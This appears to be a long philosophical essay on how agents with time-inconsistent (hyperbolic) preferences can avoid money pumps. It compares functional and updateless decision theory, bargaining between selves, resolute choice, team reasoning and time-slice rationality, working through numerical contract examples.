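*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case from Parfit. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but is very good at telling whether a traveller will pay, and leaves behind anyone who won't.

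A CDT traveller who reached town would have no reason to pay, since the lift would be over. The driver predicts this and drives away. An EDT traveller has the same problem, because once they are safe in town, paying is not evidence of a better outcome. An FDT traveller would pay, so the driver takes them.

Friday's self is in a similar position. The earlier self spares it the first contract, a benefit of 10, and in return Friday's self gives up 2.75 by refusing the loan.

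In the desert, the traveller would gladly have signed a binding promise to pay, and still wants the same things in town, whereas Thursday's self and Friday's self want different things. Friday's self therefore can't justify refusing the loan by saying that it would have made the same promise on Thursday, since by Thursday's weights the best promise would have been to refuse the loan even after signing the first contract. It has to justify the refusal by its own weights, and it can, because it prefers 0 to −7.25.

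### What the argument needs

The earlier self has to predict the later one well. It refuses the first contract only if it is more than about 82% sure that the later self will respond by refusing the loan. If the earlier self always acts on its predictions, the later self does better by being trustworthy as long as those predictions are right more than about 58% of the time. So even if the later self is perfectly trustworthy, the earlier self may sign the first contract because it isn't sure enough that the later self will refuse the loan.

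FDT does not help a naive agent. Its earlier self expects the later self to refuse the loan regardless, so it signs the first contract to gain 20.25. On Friday the later self knows that nobody predicted its choice correctly, so it signs too.

The later self also has to use the decision procedure that the earlier self imagines it using. Small errors don't always ruin the prediction. In Yudkowsky's example, if two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would still have a good idea of the right answer. But the prediction fails if Thursday's self imagines a calm successor and Friday's self grabs whatever cash it sees. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists cases that the theory didn't yet cover, including computations whose correlation is uncertain and computations that reason about each other without exact simulation. Both conditions usually apply when a self predicts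 its successor.

The least settled requirement is an account of what would have happened if the procedure had given a different answer. For a deterministic agent, the procedure's answer is a mathematical fact, just as 123 × 456 = 56,088 is. Asking what the earlier self would have done if the later self's procedure had answered "sign" is like asking what the Mars display would have shown if 123 × 456 had been 56,089. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT requires a theory of counterpossibles, and that its defenders admit they lack a satisfactory one.

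The answer seems obvious for the two contracts only because we know how the prediction works in that example. Suppose instead that the earlier self relied on a rule of thumb, such as "I usually keep my word". It is unclear whether that rule would have been different if the later self's procedure had recommended signing this particular loan.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to avoid counterpossibles. Its agents use a form of EDT in which an agent's beliefs about its own policy are tied to its beliefs about agents that function similarly. An agent that considers cooperating also raises its estimate that similar agents will cooperate. The paper claims that this captures some core intuitions behind FDT without logical counterfactuals, which it calls FDT's "most problematic element".

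That may be enough when the other player's move is still unknown, but it probably wouldn't protect the later self here, because the later self has already seen the earlier one refuse. The loan looks like a free 2.75, as it does under ordinary EDT.

### TDT on a diet

Some people have tried this reasoning on themselves. *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT* (2011) describes a student who bought garlic knots from a pizza shop on the way home each day. He asked himself whether he would give up the knots if he could enjoy, that same day, the full effect of never having eaten them. He decided that he would, and stopped buying them. He then made other food choices the same way, reminding himself that he was deciding what he would always do in that situation. People sometimes object that nobody meets other TDT agents in everyday life, but he replied that you are always linked to yourself.

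If the example agent chooses between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday every week, it can choose a policy for all the weeks at once. Under FDT, waiting this week means waiting every week. Tuesday's self loses 2.5 now and gains 6.3 for each later week, so one later week is enough to make waiting worthwhile. A long record of past choices can weaken this reason under EDT but not under FDT, where the connection between this week's choice and later ones doesn't depend on how much the agent learns from one more choice.

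The connection depends on the choices being alike. One commenter used the method for flossing and thought it worked because every evening was much the same. Another objected that people often stop eating junk food *because* they have eaten it all week. The decision then depends on recent history, which is different every day.

Several commenters doubted that TDT contributed anything. One thought it was enough to notice that overeating was a daily strategy rather than a single lapse. Another pointed out that Ainslie's theory already explains the behaviour. A defender replied that TDT matters if the eater discounts hyperbolically, because the eater's earlier and later selves may then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier self can't force the later one to abstain.

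Another comment attributed the success to imagining the benefits as already present. If so, the student may have changed what he valued as well as how he chose, because someone who imagines enjoying a distant benefit today gives it full weight. For the runner whose pleasure from skipping is 7, FDT gives Monday's self no reason to train. But if that self imagined Saturday's harm of 10 as immediate, it would train, because the harm would outweigh the pleasure.

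The student admits that most diets like his fail, and he credits his success partly to his unusually strong willpower and his liking for rules. His case is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for others.

### Whose utility function UDT uses

Under FDT, the current self uses its own weights to decide how much to help the later self. Under UDT, every self should instead follow the policy that looked best from a single starting point. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a response to dynamic inconsistency, and its main example is hyperbolic discounting.

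Ignoring later observations makes no difference to the two contracts, because both selves know all the terms and neither learns anything between Thursday and Friday. UDT needs a utility function for the whole sequence to choose a policy, but the selves disagree about what the payments are worth, so each would supply a different one.

| Policy | Earlier self | Later self | Exponential discounters who would choose it |
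|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only the first contract | 20.25 | −10 | δ above 0.55 |
| Sign neither | 0 | 0 | δ between about 0.476 and 0.55 |
| Sign only the loan | −24.75 | 2.75 | δ below about 0.476 |

All three policies avoid the sure loss. The best policy is to sign only the first contract under the earlier self's utility function, and to sign only the loan under the later self's.

UDT doesn't protect the agent if each self applies it with its own utility function. On Thursday the agent signs the first contract, as the earlier self's best policy requires. On Friday the later self wishes the agent hadn't signed, but given that it has, signing the loan gives the later self −7.25 instead of −10, so the agent signs that too. To prevent this, the agent has to use one ranking of policies on both days.

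*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Wei Dai, 2023) puts this problem first in a list of open questions. Caring most about today is an example of an indexical value, one that refers to "me" or "now". Wei Dai notes that agents with such values would want to change themselves, and that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent has none. UDT makes this assumption because its utility function assigns a value to a whole course of events and doesn't depend on what day it is. The example agent does have indexical values, since "today" refers to a different day each morning. So somebody has to decide which day's values to use before the agent can apply UDT.

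An obvious choice is an earlier self that both of the others descend from. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes updateless agents as coordinating on the preferences of a common ancestor, and treats one version of UDT as equivalent to planning consistently over time. This works well for the runner, because Sunday's self wants training on both days. It treats the selves less evenly in the contracts case. Wednesday's self, like Thursday's, weights Friday and Saturday equally, so the agent would sign only the first contract and the later self would get −10.

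For a hyperbolic discounter, the result can also depend on which earlier self the agent chooses. Suppose the adversary charges $75 on Friday for $100 on Saturday, and the agent weights a payoff t days away by 1/(1+1.2t). The self a week before Friday would pay up to $89 and so wants to sign, but the self a day before would pay only $65 and doesn't. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a similar difficulty for causal theorists who evaluate policies in advance. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent's genes, a commitment made after birth can't affect the prediction, but one made before birth might, if one imagines that the agent could choose its own genes.

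In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai contrasts freezing one's present values with rewinding them to an earlier state. An AI that judged itself by its current values would freeze them, but a human might decide that a past change in their values was a mistake and undo it. In his example, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2, but afterwards the copy takes the 1. Wei Dai points out that people who rewound their values far enough would no longer be selfish. Similarly, if the example agent rewound its values to before all the days in question, none of those days would be special to it.

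The selves could also share the decision. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes the current self as deciding on behalf of a collective of past, present and future selves. It should consider all their values, perhaps giving its own a bit more weight. If the agent adds the two selves' payoffs with equal weight, signing only the first contract gives the highest total, 10.25. Signing neither is best only if the later self's payoff gets between about 2 and 9 times as much weight as the earlier self's.

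Letting the current self count for more brings back part of the problem. Suppose the deciding self gives itself double weight. On Thursday the agent will pay up to $71 of Friday's money for $100 on Saturday, and on Friday it will sell the $100 for anything above about $55. The adversary can still gain up to about $16, down from a maximum of almost $55.

### Bargaining between selves

Replying to the 2008 money pump, Wei Dai mentioned that reasoning like TDT's might give the earlier self some bargaining power. Without an agreement, the agent signs both contracts, which gives the earlier self −4.5 and the later self −7.25. Each self can guarantee itself at least that much by signing, so neither should accept less. The later self would therefore reject "sign only the first contract", and the earlier self would reject "sign only the loan". Of the three policies in the table, only "sign neither"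 is better for both selves than no agreement.

The selves have more possible deals if they can agree to let chance decide. The earlier self could demand a 72% chance of signing only the first contract and a 28% chance of signing neither. That deal is worth about 14.6 to the earlier self and −7.2 to the later one, which is still slightly better for the later self than no agreement. The later self could demand an 18% chance of signing only the loan. It would gain about 0.5, and the earlier self would get about −4.46, barely better than its fallback of −4.5.

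It isn't clear which deal the selves should choose. The Thursday self comes before the Friday self, but if each settles its policy by predicting the other's, coming first doesn't determine which of them gets to make the final demand. Yudkowsky called "who acts first" in such negotiations an open problem. If both selves insist on their own favourite deal, they reach no agreement, and the adversary collects the sure loss.

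One commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 post was more optimistic, and argued that rational agents should be able to settle disagreements between versions of themselves by internal negotiation. The commenter saw both selfishness between copies and hyperbolic discounting as disagreements of this kind. In the commenter's model, each player first demands the best result it could possibly get, then gradually lowers its demand until the players' demands are compatible.

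Here the earlier self would first demand 20.25 and the later self 2.75. Suppose both lower their demands towards their fallbacks at the same relative speed. If they can sign only whole contracts, they agree to sign neither. If they can sign part of a contract, they agree sooner, on about 30% of the first contract. The agent then pays $16.50 on Friday for $30 on Saturday, which is worth about 6 to the earlier self and −3 to the later one.

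The commenter accepted that if one player comes down much more slowly than the other, they may both end up defecting. The theory was unfinished, and the commenter withdrew some earlier claims about it during the discussion. Wei Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. Earlier and later selves also never meet to negotiate. On Thursday the earlier self has to imagine the whole negotiation, and on Friday the later self has to reach the same result, so the agreement requires the same accurate prediction that FDT does.

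### Giving up a certain gain

The most common criticism of FDT is that it tells agents to reject gains they could certainly have. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He thinks an agent should rationally take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes only one box leaves with $1,000,000. Schwarz judges each choice by the options the agent has when making it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well agents do when they follow it. By Schwarz's standard, the later self should sign the loan once the earlier self has refused the first contract.

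MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with higher stakes. You can see a bomb in the left of two boxes, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor that is almost never wrong put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and would have left it out if it had expected you to take the left. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the bomb in it will kill you, because people with that policy almost never find a bomb there.

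Defenders reply that, before looking, you would have wanted to bind yourself to take the left box. A critic can answer that you didn't bind yourself, and now you can see the bomb. This answer is stronger when the promise would have come from an earlier self with different values. If UDT uses the earlier self's utility function, the later self must refuse the loan and accept −10, when signing would give it −7.25. No policy chosen for the later self's own benefit would require this.

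In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends Hedden's view of rationality, on which there is no unified decision-maker who must make all the selves' choices fit together. In a 2024 post, Schwarz similarly holds that the preferences that matter are those the agent has when it chooses, and that an agent should treat its future self as it would treat somebody else. These views support the later self's refusal to be bound by the earlier self's ranking. They are weaker objections to the argument from FDT, because that argument appeals to the later self's own preferences, though Schwarz would still reject it for ignoring what is already fixed.

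Two papers from 2026 defend causal reasoning in other ways. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that a decision theory should work for problems that could actually arise, and that CDT gives the right answers to these. It considers a version of the smoking example in which the lesion affects people's decision rule. It argues that FDT should recommend smoking there, because the choices of other people who share your decision function don't matter to you. That argument doesn't extend to past and future selves, because Thursday's signature matters a great deal to Friday's self.

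*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories by the average utility of the agents who follow them. It proves that CDT does better than EDT, and that a theory it calls PDT does best of all. Both results assume that the agents' models are correct and that their decision theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. The second assumption seems to fail for the contracts, because the earlier self responds on Thursday to the later self's decision theory, before the later self has acted. So the theorem doesn't show that the later self should sign.

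Prediction creates another problem, because an agent can gain by *appearing* to follow TDT. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined submitting a program to a group of TDT programs. Each program plays one prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent it faces. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its opponent gets 0. If a TDT program is equally likely to face another TDT program or a submitted CDT program, it expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5.

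Yudkowsky suggested that the TDT programs might instead defect whenever somebody submitted a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting them, but he wasn't sure. Wei Dai still listed a similar puzzle as unsolved in 2023. In the case of the example agent, the later self does best if the earlier self wrongly trusts it and refuses the first contract, because the later self can then sign the loan and gain 2.75. The earlier self should therefore want good evidence about how the later self will decide, and a sincere resolution on Thursday may not be enough.

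An updateless policy can be more flexible than a lock, because it can require the later self to refuse the loan except in an emergency. But this helps only if the policy was based on sensible beliefs. In a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a critic accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible by its prior, but thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because bad priors could trap them. For example, if the earlier self is certain that every supposed emergency will be an excuse, its policy will be to refuse the loan even in a real emergency, however good the evidence.

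### Whether the utility function has changed

If the agent always follows the earlier self's best policy, it makes the same choices as an agent that froze its weights on Thursday, at least when both selves know the same facts. Both agents sign only the first contract. The later self's weights no longer affect what the agent does, so an observer couldn't tell from the choices whether the agent had changed its utility function or its decision theory.

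Freezing the agent's weights keeps its later self from wanting the loan, whereas under UDT the later self may still want the loan but turn it down, which resembles resolute choice. If it stopped following UDT on Friday, it would sign. But it isn't obvious that a machine "wants" something its decision procedure never uses. If its programmers wrote the earlier self's weights into the part that ranks policies, those weights would be its utility function in the ordinary sense, and the later self's weights would be unused numbers.

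FDT with each self's own weights is a clearer case of changing only the decision theory. The agent refuses both contracts, but it still plans on Monday to wait for the 30 and then, if the choice comes up only once, takes the 16 on Tuesday. An exponential discounter would not reverse its plan this way. The weights of 1 and 0.45 still determine what each self will give up, and the later self refuses the loan only because it values being trustworthy more than the 2.75.

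A commenter on the diet post suggested that the agent could either adopt TDT or switch to exponential preferences. The commenter compared exponential preferences to moral ones because an agent might not want either at first but would benefit from having them when dealing with others, including its future self. The example agent can also get this benefit by bargaining. If its selves agree to sign neither contract, it acts as though δ were about 0.5 with this adversary, without having to use that δ for every other choice.

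Some critics think that adopting FDT is itself a form of commitment. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* considers a case where a CDT agent would steal from an employer but an agent that had decided to follow FDT would not, and asks why the agent may bind itself by deciding to follow FDT but not in any other way. The same question arises if Thursday's self can install FDT in Friday's self. With that much control, it could install a simple rule against loans and keep the 20.25 for itself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* likewise suggests that supporters of FDT and UDT are mainly making claims about commitments, and that this is why they and academic decision theorists keep talking past each other.

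The AI researcher Paul Christiano also thinks the dispute over updatelessness is largely about words. In an interview that *Christiano decision theory excerpt* reproduces, he says the two communities are interested in different questions and use words like "right" differently. The interviewer takes him to mean that people largely agree about which decision theory to program into an AI. But people who agree on UDT would still have to choose a utility function for it. The example agent would sign only the first contract if it used Thursday's utility function, and only the loan if it used Friday's.

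## Repair by keeping to a plan or acting as a team over time

Philosophers were debating a simpler repair, called resolute choice, before anyone proposed FDT or UDT. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out, even if it would rather do something else when the time comes.

### Giving in, buying a lock or keeping the plan

Bermúdez uses a small decision tree to compare resolute choice with the alternatives. At the first branch, the agent can make a commitment that guarantees the larger, later reward, minus a deduction for committing. If it doesn't commit, it reaches a second branch, where it can take the smaller, sooner reward or wait for the larger one.

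Suppose the example agent faces its usual choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, but on Monday it can buy a lock that forces it to wait. The lock costs 4, which the seller deducts from the 30.

| | What the agent gets | Value to Monday's self | Value to Tuesday's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the lock | 26 on Wednesday | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Gives in | 16 on Tuesday | 7.2 | 16 |
| Keeps the plan | 30 on Wednesday | 13.5 | 13.5 |

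A naive agent expects to keep its plan and then gives in. A sophisticated agent buys the lock, because Monday's self prefers 11.7 to 7.2. A resolute agent waits without buying the lock and saves the 4, so both of its selves do better than the sophisticated agent's selves.

The lock matters even though the resolute agent doesn't buy it. If no lock were for sale, an agent without resolve would take the 16, and Tuesday's self would gain nothing from a resolution to wait. With a lock for sale, an agent without resolve ends up with the 26, which Tuesday's self likes less than the 30.

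Andreou suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to remove or penalise an option may be "a needlessly roundabout route". Agents would need such measures only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve.

Resoluteness conflicts with the textbook rule that only present preferences count, which decision theorists call the separability of preferences over time. Two agents with the same weights might both choose between the 16 and the 30 on Tuesday, one after resolving on Monday to wait and the other with no plan. If their preferences are separable, they must choose alike, so both take the 16. A resolute agent lets Monday's plan affect its choice, so, as Bermúdez points out, it doesn't maximise expected utility.

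A defender of resolute choice has to explain how an agent can rationally act against its strongest present preference. Saying that the agent wants to keep its plan more than it wants the 16 doesn't explain this. In Bermúdez's example, a designated driver declines a drink. If the driver wants to stay sober more than they want the drink, they are just doing what they most want, and it is hard to see how they are exercising self-control.

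### Two defences of resolute choice

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, examines the two best-known defences, by the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier.

McClennen compares the resolute agent with a sophisticated one. Resolution is justified if every self, judging by its own preferences at the time, does at least as well as it would under sophisticated choice, and at least one does better. The example in the table meets this condition, since both selves prefer 13.5 to 11.7. McClennen treats this as cooperation between selves, each of which has a reason to do its part because it gains.

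Gauthier's defence begins with Hume's two farmers. If the one whose corn ripens first could sincerely promise to return his neighbour's help, both would save their harvests. But he can promise sincerely only if he expects to see a reason to keep his word after his neighbour has helped him. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating, not single acts, by how well they serve the agent. On this view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it.

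Gauthier proposes that an agent who has given an assurance should ask two questions before keeping it:

1. How well would I have done if I had never given it?
2. How well will I do if I keep it?

The agent should keep its word unless doing so would leave it worse off than if it had made no promise. The same test works for resolutions. Without a resolution, Monday's self would have bought the lock, and Tuesday's self would have got 11.7. Keeping the resolution gives Tuesday's self 13.5, so it waits. If there had been no lock to buy, Tuesday's self would have got 16 without a resolution, which is more than 13.5, so it may give in.

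*Managing Temptation* (Williamson, 2024) describes a different version of McClennen's view, in which agents who make plans also acquire the goal of being steadfast. By Tuesday, such an agent prefers to keep its plan. This would change the agent's utility function. Tuesday's self loses 2.5 by waiting, so if it values steadfastness at more than 2.5, it now prefers to wait. Gauthier's agent still prefers the 16 but waits anyway, so only its decision rule has changed.

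### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about whether a rational agent could even form such a plan. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your intention, and the money will be in your account by morning. You can then decide not to drink the toxin and still keep the money.

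You would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will get you nothing except the illness. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. (The rules forbid tricks such as hiring somebody to punish you if you don't.)

Gauthier's questions imply that you should drink. If you had never formed the intention, you would have no money, but if you carry it out, you will be rich and ill for a day. Someone who really decides this way can form the intention tonight and win the prize, which a follower of the textbook rule can't do. The objection is that they gain nothing by drinking the poison in the afternoon. Critics of FDT make the same complaint about the traveller who pays the driver after reaching town.

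In the toxin puzzle, you prefer today and tomorrow to have the money without drinking. The example agent has an additional problem, because its later self wants something different from its earlier self. A defence of resolution could therefore solve the toxin puzzle and still fail for the example agent.

The philosopher Richard Holton tries to avoid the difficulty by arguing that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution. If Tuesday's self never asks whether to wait, it never has to act against the answer. But Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, notes that this doesn't help an agent who has already reopened the question, and Holton agrees that it would then be rational for the agent to change its mind. Gold also finds the position odd, because if you remember that you resolved not to eat a second biscuit, you can easily infer that you now want one.

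An agent can also break a resolution without reconsidering it. Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* describes a writer who sets aside a morning to work on a paper and never abandons the plan, but goes out for coffee, reformats the bibliography and stares at the bookshelf, and by noon has written almost nothing. This is possible because the decision to write all morning doesn't settle exactly which acts are compatible with it. Similarly, an agent that has resolved to avoid expensive loans might still sign one that the adversary calls an advance, though the resolution is harder to get around if it names the contract.

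### When an agent may break its plan

A resolute agent also needs to know when to give up a plan. Williamson illustrates Andreou's answer with an academic who has a paper to write and a new video game. Every day he would rather play one more day and write one day less, but he would also rather spend all 30 days writing than all 30 playing. These preferences are circular, like J's preferences about his brownies. The academic sensibly plans to play for ten days and then stop.

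On day 11 he would still like one more day of play. Under Andreou's rule, he may break the plan for a reason only if he could consistently act on reasons of that kind and still reach an acceptable result. "One more day of play is better than one more day of writing" is just as good a reason on day 12 and every day after. If he consistently acted on it, he would never write the paper, so he has to stop playing. A family emergency would justify a break, because he could interrupt his work for every real emergency and still finish the paper.

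This resembles Ainslie's idea of treating today's choice as a test case, but it doesn't depend on using today's choice to predict later ones. The academic has to stop even if playing today would make him no more likely to play tomorrow.

Williamson thinks the main accounts of planning share the modest principle that an agent who has made a rational plan and reaches the situation it planned for should carry out the plan unless its preferences or beliefs have changed. The principle applies to the academic, who has the same circular preferences every day, but not to the example agent, whose preferences change every morning. Resoluteness is therefore easier to defend for J and the academic than for an agent with present bias.

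The earlier plan is not always the wiser one. Thoma mentions Andreou's case of a woman who makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her preference at that moment may be a better guide to what she cares about than her earlier decision.

### Team reasoning

In Gold's account, a self can follow a plan without acting against what it is trying to achieve, because it can stop deliberating as a separate self. Gold takes the idea from team reasoning, a theory about groups of people. Each prisoner in the standard dilemma asks "What should I do?", and the answer is to defect. If they ask "What should *we* do?", the answer is clearly not that both should defect. Applied to the runner with one session on Monday and one on Tuesday, the reasoning has four steps:

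1. Tuesday's self identifies with the runner over time, so it sees the choice as one for the whole person.
2. It compares every combination of choices from the whole person's point of view. If the person weights all days equally, skipping a session gains 6 and loses 10. Training on both days is therefore worth 0, skipping one session −4 and skipping both −8.
3. It picks the best combination, which is to train on both days, and finds its own part in it.
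4. It does its part and trains.

Reasoning as a team works in some cases where the selves aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. If skipping gives a pleasure of 7, Monday's self would rather that both selves skipped, and FDT gives it no reason to train. The person as a whole still loses 3 from each skipped session, so a Monday self that reasons as part of the team trains. A Tuesday self that reasons the same way waits for the 30, although by its own weights it gets nothing in return.

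Gold distinguishes team reasoning from caring about other selves. In the pass-or-fail version of Jo's exam, each day of study is worth −3 to Jo, and passing, which takes two days of study, is worth 10. Two selves who care equally about all the days can still fail. If each expects the other to rest, both will rest, because studying alone would lose 3 and gain nothing. A team reasoner compares plans for both days. Studying on both is worth 4, resting on both 0 and studying on only one −3, so it studies.

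A self doesn't have to work all this out again each day, because an earlier self can choose the plan and store it in memory, much as a football coach tells each player what to do. Gold thinks an intention is a plan stored in this way. This also explains how someone can sensibly form an intention that a later self might ignore, since any later self that does identify with the person can follow the plan. If Jo's second self will rest unless it identifies with her, the first should study only if it thinks the chance that the second will identify with her is above 3/7, or about 43%.

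Team reasoning doesn't obviously solve the toxin puzzle, however. By the afternoon, the whole person is also better off not drinking.

### What makes a self identify with the person

Gold describes two ways a self may feel connected to past and future selves, both from the psychologist William James. It may feel continuous with the selves just before and after it because they are so similar. Or it may recognise that a past or future self belongs to the same person, as a farmer recognises cattle by their brand. Remembering a plan can encourage this recognition by reminding the self that it belongs to someone with a past and a future. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, Gold suggests that temptation may discourage it by drawing attention to how far the self's interests differ from the person's.

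There is some indirect evidence for this. Gold cites experiments by Dan Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their later selves were more patient. When the experimenters weakened that feeling, people became less patient. But as Gold acknowledges, people who feel connected to a later self may just care about it more. Gold also points to borderline personality disorder, in which an unstable sense of self often accompanies impulsive behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because both traits are among the criteria for diagnosing the disorder.

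None of this shows that a self *ought* to identify with the person, and Gold concedes that it can be instrumentally rational to give in to temptation. Instrumental rationality is about how to achieve the aims one already has. A self that identifies with the person has the person's aims and should resist, while one that doesn't has only its own aims and may give in. Because a self's aims depend on whether it identifies with the person, it can't use them to decide whether to do so. Appealing to the greater good doesn't settle the matter either. If a self should join a larger unit because more value is at stake, Gold asks why it should stop at one person and not include all of humanity.

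Gold therefore looks for support outside instrumental rationality. Christine Korsgaard argues that our projects take time, so we have to regard ourselves as lasting agents to pursue them. Michael Bratman appeals to the aim of governing one's own life, though he doesn't think rationality requires anyone to have it. Both are plausible reasons for a person with long-term projects, but it isn't clear that they apply to a machine that has only a discount function and a bank account.

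Gold's concession also makes the repair hard to classify. The self still has its own weights of 1 and 0.45, but it acts on different ones while it identifies with the person. Gold describes this as a change in who is acting, not in the payoffs. But if a new unit of agency brings new aims, the repair changes more than the decision rule.

### Thoma's objections

Thoma thinks that both traditional defences of resolute choice fail if success means serving one's present preferences. In her main example, someone plans to watch one episode of a series during a coffee break. Beforehand, they prefer one episode to none, and none to two. After the first episode, they prefer two to one, and one to none. Later they return to their original ranking. A sophisticated viewer foresees that they would watch a second episode after the first, so they watch none, although they prefer one to none at every point.

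Gauthier's defence requires a way of deliberating that is best by the agent's own preferences. The farmers' preferences stay the same and so provide a fixed standard, but the viewer's change. Before the break, the best rule by the viewer's preferences is to stop after one episode. After the first episode, when the viewer has to keep that resolution, the best rule by their new preferences is one that allows a second.

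Gauthier answers that even while tempted, the viewer wants to watch only one episode in *tomorrow's* break, and so has a reason to adopt a general rule of stopping. Thoma replies that the viewer would like the rule even better with an exception for today, and that instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to treat similar cases alike.

A defender could reply that the exception backfires if the earlier self can predict it. A viewer whose rule allowed a second episode today would have foreseen watching it and so watched nothing, which is the worst result for the tempted self too. But Thoma could point out that the tempted self has already seen the first episode and can no longer lose it. Schwarz and the defenders of FDT have the same dispute.

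McClennen's defence requires the selves to cooperate as two people might, but Thoma doubts that they can. If they are separate agents, the tempted self never agreed to the resolution. Thoma imagines a farmer who takes a break halfway through his harvest and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished it, hoping for help in return. It would be nice to return the favour, but the farmer isn't irrational if he doesn't.

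If the selves are instead a single agent, that agent has changed its mind. If the neighbour took a dislike to the farmer and now wanted to harvest alone, it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping just because he had promised to. Cooperation between selves would require the later self to see the resolution as its own without letting its new preferences override the old ones, and Thoma doesn't see how it could do both.

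Gold replies that Thoma's argument confuses how selves relate to each other with how they relate to the person. Considered as a separate self, the later self can put its own preferences ahead of the earlier self's. But the person hasn't changed their mind, and has thought all along that one biscuit was better than two. Gold compares the selves to a country's successive governments. Each can repeal the laws it inherits, but they all act for the same country, and a government can sign treaties that bind later ones.

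This explains how a later self could regard an earlier resolution as its own. But, as Gold accepts, it doesn't show that a self that thinks only of itself is making a mistake. The two philosophers disagree less on that point than it first appears.

Thoma's own solution is to stop measuring success by present preferences. A tempted person's preferences may not reflect their deeper concerns. If those concerns are stable and favour stopping after one episode, then stopping is rational for the ordinary reason that it gets the person what they want, and no special theory of resolution is needed. If the deeper concerns change, the original problem returns.

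Thoma also considers a special case in which the deeper concerns allow more than one ranking. Suppose the example agent's concerns permit it to value a Saturday dollar at anything from 45 cents to a full dollar of Friday's money. Both Thursday's ranking and Friday's are then acceptable, but no acceptable ranking favours losing $5 on each day, so the agent has a good reason to pick one ranking and keep to it. This might describe many people, but it doesn't describe the example agent as defined, because that agent's concerns consist only of its weights of 1 and 0.45.

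### Whether rationality applies only to a self at one time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden holds that, when judging rationality, your relationship to your earlier self is no different from your relationship to another person. Hedden bases this partly on puzzles about personal identity in which it is unclear whether an earlier and a later self are the same person. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, reports that Hedden still places rationality in the momentary self rather than the person who lasts over time.

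A later self can still learn from an earlier one. If you remember concluding last night that a deal was bad, that memory is evidence about the deal, as a friend's opinion would be. But your earlier resolution has no more authority over you than a friend's resolution would.

A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* explains the appeal of the opposite view. Someone who wants a degree has to choose a subject and keep studying it for years, which seems to require a stable plan. Hedden's defenders can reply that each self that wants the degree already has a reason to keep studying. That works as long as every self still wants the degree enough, but the example agent has a problem because its selves don't keep wanting the same thing.

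### What Friday's self should do

These views differ in the case of the two contracts. Suppose the adversary will offer the loan on Friday whatever happens, and the agent resolved on Thursday to refuse it. Without a resolution, a sophisticated agent would sign both contracts, giving the earlier self −4.5 and the later self −7.25.

| View | If the agent didn't sign the first contract | If it did |
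|---|---|---|
| Hedden, with choice by present preferences | Sign the loan | Sign the loan |
| Gauthier's two questions | Refuse | Sign the loan |
| McClennen's test of mutual gain | Refuse | Sign the loan |
| A strong desire to be steadfast | Refuse | Refuse |
| Andreou's rule | Refuse | Unclear |
| Gold, if the self identifies with the person | Refuse | Refuse |

Under Hedden's view, Friday's self treats Thursday's resolution like a stranger's. Signing gains it 2.75 in either case, so it signs. (Hedden's view concerns whose attitudes count, so a self that accepted it could still refuse the loan by using FDT.)

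Under Gauthier's test, Friday's self compares keeping the resolution with the −7.25 it would have got without one. If the agent didn't sign the first contract, refusing the loan gives it 0, so it refuses. If the agent did sign, refusing would give it −10, so it is free to sign the loan. McClennen's test gives the same result, because signing neither is better for both selves than signing both, while signing only the first contract is worse for the later self. Thursday's self can therefore expect cooperation only if it gives up the first contract.

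A desire to be steadfast lacks this protection. If Friday's self values keeping to plans at more than 2.75, it refuses the loan whatever Thursday's self has done. Thursday's self can exploit this by signing the first contract and planning for Friday's self to refuse the loan. The agent avoids a sure loss, but Thursday's self gets all of the gain.

Andreou's rule is harder to apply because it requires an acceptable result, and the selves disagree about which result that is. If every self signed whatever looked good by its own day's weights, the agent would lose $5 on each day. Friday's self therefore can't break a plan to sign neither contract just because signing looks good by Friday's weights. But once the agent has signed the first contract, Friday's self prefers the sure loss to refusing the loan, and Thursday's self has the opposite preference.

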